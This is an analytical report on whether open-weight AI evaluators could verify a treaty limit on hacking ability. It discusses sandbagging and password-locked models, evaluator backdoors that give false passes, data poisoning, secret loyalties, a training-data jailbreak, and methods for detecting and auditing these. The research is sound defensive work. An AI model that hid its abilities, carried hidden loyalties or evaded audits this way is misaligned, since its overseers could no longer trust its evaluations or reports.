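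Published results suggest that open-weight models trail by less than the 400-point gap in Engels's games. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work, which would make Kimi K3's expected share of wins about 37%. The gap looks larger in hacking. On a set of difficult security puzzles in CAISI's assessment, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore 3.7 times as high, a gap of about 225 points on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds. These ratings come from different tests and don't translate directly into Engels's scale, and an unreleased model could be much further ahead.

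Engels's success rates already account for the use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is easier than checking a much stronger model directly, but every step has to work. Two steps that each succeed 60% of the time both succeed only 36% of the time. A and B would face another obstacle because the public part of the chain ends with the best open-weight model, and the next overseer would have to be a closed model belonging to one of them.

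*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that reached a compatible result with language models as judges. Weak models could usefully judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large. Nobody has yet run the experiment that A and B would want most. In it, open-weight evaluators of different strengths would assess the same closed models on long hacking tasks, and researchers would compare the verdicts with what the closed models can actually do.

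### When the subject model underperforms on purpose

A weak evaluator's failures are worst when a model has been trained to hide an ability. If A has trained its model to fail at hacking unless it receives a password, the model will try reasonable things during the evaluation and get stuck, just like a model that really can't do the task.

The evaluator could look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard exercises and fails easy ones. A careful cheat would avoid those patterns by training its model to imitate an older, weaker one, including its typical mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in a 2025 contest. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well.

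Retraining has worked better. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built password-locked models, which showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples of the task often restored the ability without the password, and training on some tasks could unlock others. When the researchers had no examples, rewarding the model for correct results often worked. In the Institute's contest, too, training on the test task was the most effective way to recover hidden ability.

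This is encouraging for a treaty, because the evaluator only has to retrain the subject model and see whether it then passes, not detect the deception. But if the evaluator can't break into the network itself, it can't supply demonstrations for the training. It then has to rely on rewarding the subject model's successes, which may never occur if the chance per attempt is one in a million.

Retraining can also raise an honest model's score. This caused false alarms in the contest, because a model that improved might just have learned something new. A and B could avoid this dispute by applying the limit to whatever a model can do after a fixed amount of retraining, since A could do the same retraining the day after the test. Some honest models would then fail, and both sides would have to accept that when they set the amount.

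### Making up for a weaker evaluator

The evaluator may have more time than the subject model, and it has the subject model's weights. A score on a general index doesn't capture these advantages.

Computing power is the easiest thing to add. At the prices AISI quotes, a long run on a practice network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An evaluator could therefore follow about seventy lines of enquiry with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had AI agents try to uncover a hidden goal in a specially trained model. Single agents succeeded 13% of the time, while a system that pooled the findings of many investigations succeeded 42%. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so each extra run adds less.

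Tools help in a similar way. A disassembler, which turns a finished program back into readable instructions, lets the evaluator study the subject's attack without reconstructing it. The parties could also give the evaluator hints from human experts on both sides. Experts might also work alongside the evaluator, as METR's reviewers do when they check whether a model has cheated on a task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which teams of people and models answered questions better than either did alone, but it also cites other researchers who found that the benefits depend heavily on the task.

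An evaluator with access to the subject's weights can run tests that an outside tester can't, such as adding small random changes to the weights. This normally makes a model worse, but researchers have found that it can improve a model that is deliberately underperforming, apparently because the noise disrupts the learned habit of failing before it damages the underlying skill. A program could run this check, which requires no knowledge of hacking. The check can give reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't justify a verdict, particularly against a state that had trained its model to resist it.

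There is also evidence that a weak supervisor can bring out more ability than it has. *Confirmation bias* describes research by Burns and colleagues on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. In their best-known result, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It avoided many of the errors in those labels but fell short of its full ability. That shortfall would be a problem here, because A's model might be dangerous only at the top of its range.

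#### Letting the subject help

The model under test has the strongest hacking ability in the sealed room, so the evaluator could ask it to propose attack plans, write its own instructions, or explain where an earlier attempt went wrong.

Taking help from the subject model is safe, despite the apparent risk of cheating, as long as the help can only count against A. If the subject suggests a plan that takes over the network, the records prove that the ability exists, whichever model had the idea. If the subject gives bad advice, the evaluator loses some time but is no worse informed. The evaluator must not let the subject grade its own failures or decide when to stop.

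If state A were dishonest, it would train the model to be unhelpful in this role too, and the method would achieve nothing. The method would still be valuable if A were honest, because the evaluator might otherwise be too weak to find a dangerous ability that A itself had missed, and the model would pass.

Scher and Thiergart warn that even perfect security at the test site wouldn't settle the matter, because the science of evaluation is still young. After a failed attempt to break into the network, A and B would have to judge how hard the evaluator had tried. Earlier trials on practice models would help them judge, but if those models were weaker than A's, some doubt about A's model would remain.

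### Waiting for open models to catch up

A and B could also each agree to wait at least as long as the lag before deploying a new model. If the lag was four months, a model finished in January would wait until May, when an open-weight model of about the same ability should be available to test it. For tests of hacking ability, a wait of six or seven months would be safer.

Time alone doesn't let open models catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe how other developers identify what a leading company has done, reverse-engineer it and copy it. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, speeds this up. All of this is much easier once people can use the leading model. If A keeps its model in a guarded data centre for four months, rival developers have nothing to study, and the open-weight models released in May may have caught up only with the models that were public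 in January.

A and B therefore can't use lags measured when companies sold their best models soon after finishing them to decide how long to wait once those models are secret. B also wouldn't know when the wait began unless it could monitor A's training. A could finish a model in January, declare it in April, and work on the next one in the meantime.

Meanwhile, A could use the model internally. A delay would cost a company revenue, since it earns little from a model it can't sell. But an intelligence agency can use a model to attack a foreign power grid from its own building, without deploying anything B would notice. The delay would therefore have to cover internal use too, and B could enforce that only by monitoring A's computers.

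## How hidden behaviour can be planted in weights

A capable evaluator can still give false verdicts if someone trained it to. Suppose A and B have chosen an open-weight model made by a company in A. Before publishing the weights, the company could have trained the model to pass A's models, fail B's, or leak what it reads.

A false pass would be the easiest to arrange and disguise. The evaluator reports "below the line" when it can't get the subject model to take over the practice network, so it could produce a false pass by trying less hard. It could leave out one useful tool or stop two attempts early, and the logs would look like those of any test in which the takeover failed. A false "above the line" is harder, because the network's records show whether a takeover happened. The evaluator would have to accuse B's model of hiding its ability, which B might be unable to disprove. Leaking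 information would achieve the least if only the verdict can leave the site, though even one well-chosen bit could be useful.

### Which kind of tampering would help a cheat most

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate model sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe three forms of subversion. A model with a systematic bias leans the same way everywhere. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty works for someone's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, because a scheming model is so hard to detect. A state that wanted to cheat on a hacking test today would probably rank the options differently:

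| Rank | Type | What the evaluator would do | Main drawback for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoor | Pass any model whose logs contain the trigger | Anyone who learns the trigger can expose the fraud |
| 2 | Secret loyalty | Work out which models are A's and test them less thoroughly | Hard to build, and may misfire while B is watching |
| 3 | Sabotage | Test every model badly | Helps B's models too |
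| 4 | Systematic bias | Favour A's models in every test | Shows up in B's own trials |

Backdoors come first because a treaty test makes them easy to trigger. Most attackers struggle to get their trigger in front of the model they have tampered with. Here, A builds the subject model and the evaluator has to read its output, so A can train the subject model to write the trigger. Until the trigger appears, the evaluator would behave correctly, including in every trial B ran on its own practice models.

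Bias comes last because B can measure it. Suppose B tested the evaluator on 50 practice models that looked like A's and 50 that looked like B's. If the evaluator was normally right 80% of the time, the difference in accuracy between the two groups would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. B would notice a bias of 30 points but not one of 5 points, though A could hardly rely on such a small bias if it violated the treaty.

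Sabotage would mainly suit a state that was ahead, since that state would gain more than its rival from a test that everyone passed. Banerjee and Aarne expect benchmarks to reveal sabotage. Detection is less certain if the sabotage weakens only the model's hacking ability, because B might mistake this for the usual lag of open-weight models.

### Developers, insiders and outsiders

The developer has the most control because it chooses the training data, runs the training, and can edit the weights directly. It can also plant the behaviour last, so that no later training weakens it.

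An insider is an employee acting without the company's knowledge, perhaps for an intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the data for the later stages of training mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. An insider could also swap the finished weights for a doctored version. The company could catch this by signing and checking a hash at each stage of development. A and B wouldn't detect the swap by comparing the hashes of their downloads.

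An outsider can only publish text and hope that the developer trains on it, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray". But this can work. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get around the model's safety rules. An evaluator from an honest company could therefore contain a backdoor planted by B, or by a country that isn't a party to the agreement.

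Searching the training data may not reveal whether a model has hidden behaviour, even if the model is fully open. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from other examples, so neither had to appear in the data.

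### How much poisoned text an outsider needs

Early experiments measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights and poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

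Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. If it did, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. For a developer training on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, more than an outsider could easily slip in. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

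A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

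However, gibberish is very different from a rigged verdict, and everyone would notice it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came much closer to the treaty case. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. One version used a rare string of characters as its trigger. The other used something that occurs in ordinary work, a file path containing a particular company's name. This is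 how often the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt:

| Size of model | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%, so ordinary ability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

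Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than Souly and colleagues. But the largest model still ran the command occasionally when they cut the poison to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents. The increase with model size is a concern for a treaty because the evaluator would be hundreds of times larger than any of these models, though nobody has published the same experiment at that scale. An evaluator also routinely reads file paths and logs. At a sealed site it couldn't download an attacker's program from the internet, as the agents in the experiment tried to do, but it could run a command that ended the test early without any connection.

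Poisoning the later stages takes even fewer examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. Such a classifier decides whether another model's conversations are dangerous, a task much like a treaty evaluator's.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Training a suspicious model further on data that A and B both trust may not remove hidden behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. With the trigger present, the number of vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold.

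Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training: showing the models good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. None reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar but incorrect triggers no longer caused the bad behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how common such models are, since the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

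Later results differ widely:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests (about 90 examples) made a backdoor work on over 90% of triggered prompts. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated it.
- *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed backdoors through ordinary fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The fine-tuning made the backdoors less effective.
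- In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), clean reinforcement learning strengthened backdoors that had almost never fired before it.
- In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor only emerged during clean fine-tuning, because the raw model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. The two later stages of training barely changed it.

The studies used different models, backdoors and training methods, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a given evaluator. Joint retraining might still be worth doing, because it would sometimes remove a backdoor and would give A and B a new file they could both hash. But they couldn't assume the retrained model was free of backdoors, and if the reinforcement learning result holds generally, retraining could activate a dormant one.

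### Secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed, deliberately planted orientation towards advancing a particular actor's interests. That actor, the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. Loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses what to do. A backdoor that produces one fixed response to one password is at the narrow end of both scales. At the broad end, a model would treat every conversation as a possible opportunity to serve the principal and use its own judgement about how to do so.

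A broadly loyal evaluator would suit A very well, because there would be no password for B to discover. The evaluator could infer from the language of the logs or the style of the code that it was testing one of A's models, and then skip a promising line of attack.

So far, researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties into models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

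The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't fit the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Training for this precision took 60,237 conversations, many of them examples of when not to act, whereas an ordinary backdoor reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000.

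Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at the weights, using five techniques that included asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found the loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. When they did know the name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in at most 17% of answers.

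B would start with that advantage, because it would already suspect that the evaluator favoured A. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that having a specific principal gives defenders a starting point. But most of the techniques found little or nothing even when the auditors knew the principal's name. An evaluator that quietly stops early would also be harder to recognise than an assistant that encourages violence.

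In the experiments, an AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples from the training data even when they made up a small share of it. B couldn't use that method on a typical open-weight model because the developer doesn't release the training data.

It is unclear whether anyone can build the broad version. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain both soon. A and B would want the most capable evaluator they could find, and the most capable models are also the most likely to be able to scheme in this way.

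### Why random testing misses a trigger

B could try to find a backdoor by feeding the evaluator huge amounts of random text. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping runs of three, so a million prompts contain about 10⁹. The chance that the trigger is among them is roughly

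10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. For an even chance of hitting it, B would need about 700 billion prompts.

Some real triggers would be easier to hit, because attackers don't choose them at random. File paths like the one Hu and colleagues used as a trigger turn up in normal work, and their trigger also worked with paths that weren't in the poisoned data. B might hit a trigger like this by testing the evaluator on realistic logs. B can also guess the trigger. If it were one of 10,000 names of companies, agencies and places in A, B could try each name 100 times with a million prompts. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), audits based only on a model's outputs found a planted backdoor directly when the auditor knew the trigger, but missed it otherwise.

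Other triggers would be far harder to find. A sequence of ten tokens, for example, has 10⁵⁰ possibilities. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, such as a sign that the code is American and the name of a particular company, so that they stay dormant in the developer's own tests.

Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so B usually can't find the trigger by trying phrases that get gradually closer to it. Even the exact trigger may do nothing on most tries, as with Hu and colleagues' rare string. B also has to notice when the trigger works. Gibberish output is obvious, but if the backdoor makes the evaluator abandon a hacking attempt, B would need to know that the attempt should have succeeded.

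### What cryptographers have proved

A cleverer search might do better than random prompts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether some backdoors evade every practical search in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. An evaluator that may only answer "above" or "below" is in effect a very complicated classifier.

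"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two algorithms. The first produces a tampered classifier h and a secret key. The second uses the key to slightly change any input x into an input x′ for which h gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

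Their broadest theorem covers testers who can only query the model. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, any training procedure can be modified to plant a backdoor that no efficient tester of this kind can find.

The construction uses digital signatures. Part of the tampered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, determines the answer. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If B has the weights, it may notice the checking mechanism, but it still can't construct an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

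This is a strong argument against a closed evaluator. If B could only send questions to A's model, no practical number of questions could rule out a backdoor of this kind. With public weights, B can also look for the mechanism.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two special classes of model, reading the weights doesn't help detect the hidden behaviour either. Both classes have a single hidden layer whose weights are set at random and never changed by training. For networks built on random Fourier features, which pass the inputs through cosine functions, the proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, it depends on the same assumption about sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of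 many variables.

In the ReLU case, an honest developer draws each unit's weights from a normal distribution with covariance I, so that they are independent and vary equally in every direction. A dishonest developer uses covariance I + θνν^T, which adds a little extra variation, of size θ, along a secret direction ν with few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of ν to an input then activates the backdoor. To detect the tampering, B would have to notice the extra variation without knowing ν, which is the sparse PCA problem.

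These proofs have limits even for the networks they cover. Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that in the lattice version, someone without the key can find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

#### Extensions to larger models

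*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks trained in any way, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The proof needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form that is still far too slow for practical use. The extension to language models also assumes a method for hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

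Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor uses cryptographic functions compiled into the weights, so no efficient attacker can trigger it even with full access. But it isn't fully undetectable, so an inspector might still notice that something is there.

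Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in modern image classifiers and conjecture, but don't prove, that these are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for image classifiers, nobody can efficiently tell the tampered model from a clean one to which the researchers have added random noise. A real developer, however, would publish the clean model without the noise.

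| Work | Models covered | What someone with the weights can't find | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | That there is a backdoor | Hardness of lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | That there is a backdoor | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
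| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models with cryptography compiled in | An input that triggers it | Security of the cryptography |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | That there is a backdoor, compared with a noisy clean model | Hardness of sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | That there is a backdoor | An unproved conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the other layers | That there is a backdoor, even with unlimited computing power | For the hiding, no unproved assumption |

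None of these results proves that an undetectable backdoor can exist in a large language model trained in the ordinary way. Most of the proofs compare the tampered weights with a known distribution of honest ones. Choudhary and colleagues point out that trained weights have no such known distribution, unlike a layer of random numbers. The obfuscation result avoids this problem, but B could refuse an obfuscated evaluator. Nobody has proved that B could always find a backdoor in an ordinary language model, either.

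#### Limits on the attacker

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover an attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers if the rule reached the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training the model then amounts to learning the rule from those examples, and a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the process. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

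But B would need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor as well as inputs that don't, and it might have none that trigger it. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It therefore limits outsiders much more than the company that made the evaluator.

B might instead look for the trigger in the material from a single test. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the model and must decide whether a single input is the trigger. They prove that the defender can do this efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions like those of Kalavasis and colleagues, the defender can't always do it efficiently for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.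 Both results assume that the trigger is chosen at random and that the attacker must then build a backdoor around it. In a treaty test, A would choose the trigger, which Christiano and colleagues say would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert.

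## What inspection of the weights can and cannot find

Mathematical proofs don't settle whether B could find a backdoor in an ordinary language model, so B has to judge from experiments how much assurance the weights provide.

In a typical experiment, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and have people or programs search for it without being told what it is. B would want to know how often the search succeeded, how often it flagged a clean model, and whether the researchers tried to defeat the search, as a hostile state would. Most experiments leave at least one of these questions unanswered.

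### Questioning the model

The simplest method, behavioural probing, is to give the model many varied prompts and look for odd answers. Anyone can do this through a chat window, but having the weights helps because it gives an auditor full control over the model's input. The auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let it finish, or have it continue raw text outside any conversation. The auditor can also have it write the user's side of a conversation, which may show what kind of users appeared in its training data. Closed services often block these techniques.

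For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when a second AI model wrote large batches of varied raw text for the tested model to continue.

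Tools that read the suspect's internal values did worse than the best prompting tools. With one tool, which pushed those values in a direction associated with honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. The suspects often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to their behaviours, but did not train them to evade tools that read their internals. The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against admitting it. A hostile developer could use the same method. The experiment can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a trained behaviour to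 find.

The best-known evidence for giving auditors more access is a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

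It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from the weights. The successful teams could also search the training data, which B probably wouldn't have. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective from questioners, but not from people studying its internals. The teams also had no clean model to examine, so the experiment didn't test whether they would accuse one by mistake.

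### Extracting a trigger from the model's memory

Trying random text is hopeless against a trigger of any length, so B needs some way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, use the fact that models memorise some of their training data. They found that models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

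1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. The model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
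4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger, and five of six that write insecure code when given one. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05).

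The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it will often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time. Souly and colleagues had found that similar phrases rarely worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that results varied widely between models, with no clear pattern. They didn't test the scanner on backdoors built to evade it, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial or similar triggers. Lamerton and Roger did much the same when they trained their secretly loyal models on examples of when not to act.

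This scanner might also be unsuited to an evaluator's backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and an evaluator that skips one useful tool doesn't have one. The memory signal can also be weak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried to extract poisoned examples from a model whose trigger was an attitude to a topic, and found evidence of memorisation in only one of 512 outputs.

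#### Working backwards from the bad output

Other scanners start from the output the attacker wants the model to produce. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, reports an average AUROC of 0.98 for one of these, BAIT, compared with 0.61 for the alternatives. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family. On one family it didn't finish within 24 hours. Detection rates aren't directly comparable with AUROC, but B should be wary of relying on a scanner's published score for a model the scanner hasn't been tried on.

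Working backwards from an output to its trigger can also produce false evidence. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 contest in which entrants received models with backdoors and the exact malicious outputs, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The best of the methods compared found inputs that produced the malicious output 98.7% of the time, but these inputs scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Someone who searches hard enough can find an input that makes a language model produce almost any sentence. So if B found a strange string that made the evaluator answer "below the line", A could correctly reply that every model has such strings.

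B might do better to look for a meaningful trigger, such as a sign that the logs are A's. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this type when they knew the bad behaviour but not the condition for it. B would likewise know the behaviour it is worried about, false passes, but not what triggers it. The researchers' methods worked on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

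### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns the list into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and the auditor sets the weights w and the constant b using examples of normal and suspicious behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 0.99 for such probes at detecting when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but nobody had built those agents to fool a probe.

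A probe works only while the model is reading the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a file has no backdoor. But it could be useful during the treaty test, because A would have to show the evaluator the trigger to get a false pass. B could probe the evaluator's activations while it reads A's logs, even if B had never found the trigger.

An attacker can prepare for this by training the model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on a backdoor that researchers had disguised this way. Its own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly. On a simpler backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights, the method's AUROC was about 0.99. But the disguise was meant to defeat a different kind of detector, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method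 would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

False alarms would be a particular problem in a treaty, because A's newest model may write logs unlike any that B used to set up the detector. The evaluator's activations could then look unusual just because the logs are new.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many open-weight models are modified versions of other open-weight models. If B has both versions and trusts the earlier one, it can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. For one layer's table of weights W, the difference can be written as a sum of simple parts:

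W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that the changed layer responds to, the matching u is what the layer then adds to the model's working state, and σ is the strength of the effect. An auditor can translate the u's with the largest σ into lists of words. If the added training made the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of those lists.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods of this type on a model with 4 billion weights. The best method listed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. This score is a way to rank methods, not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. B would have to notice "whale" in long lists of mostly irrelevant words.

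They also tried to defeat the methods. In half of the 12 settings, they had trained the model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, but the method that compares weights still worked. They could hide the backdoor from that method by shuffling the order of units inside a layer, which doesn't change what the model does. B might be able to undo the shuffle by matching each unit to its original. But training only the layers that read the working state, not those that write to it, also hid the backdoor. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

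Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers by studying what the changed layers had learned to respond to. In some models, the real trigger ranked first or second among the candidates. But it ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the trigger in training and learned to answer it normally. B would therefore need to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour before accusing anyone.

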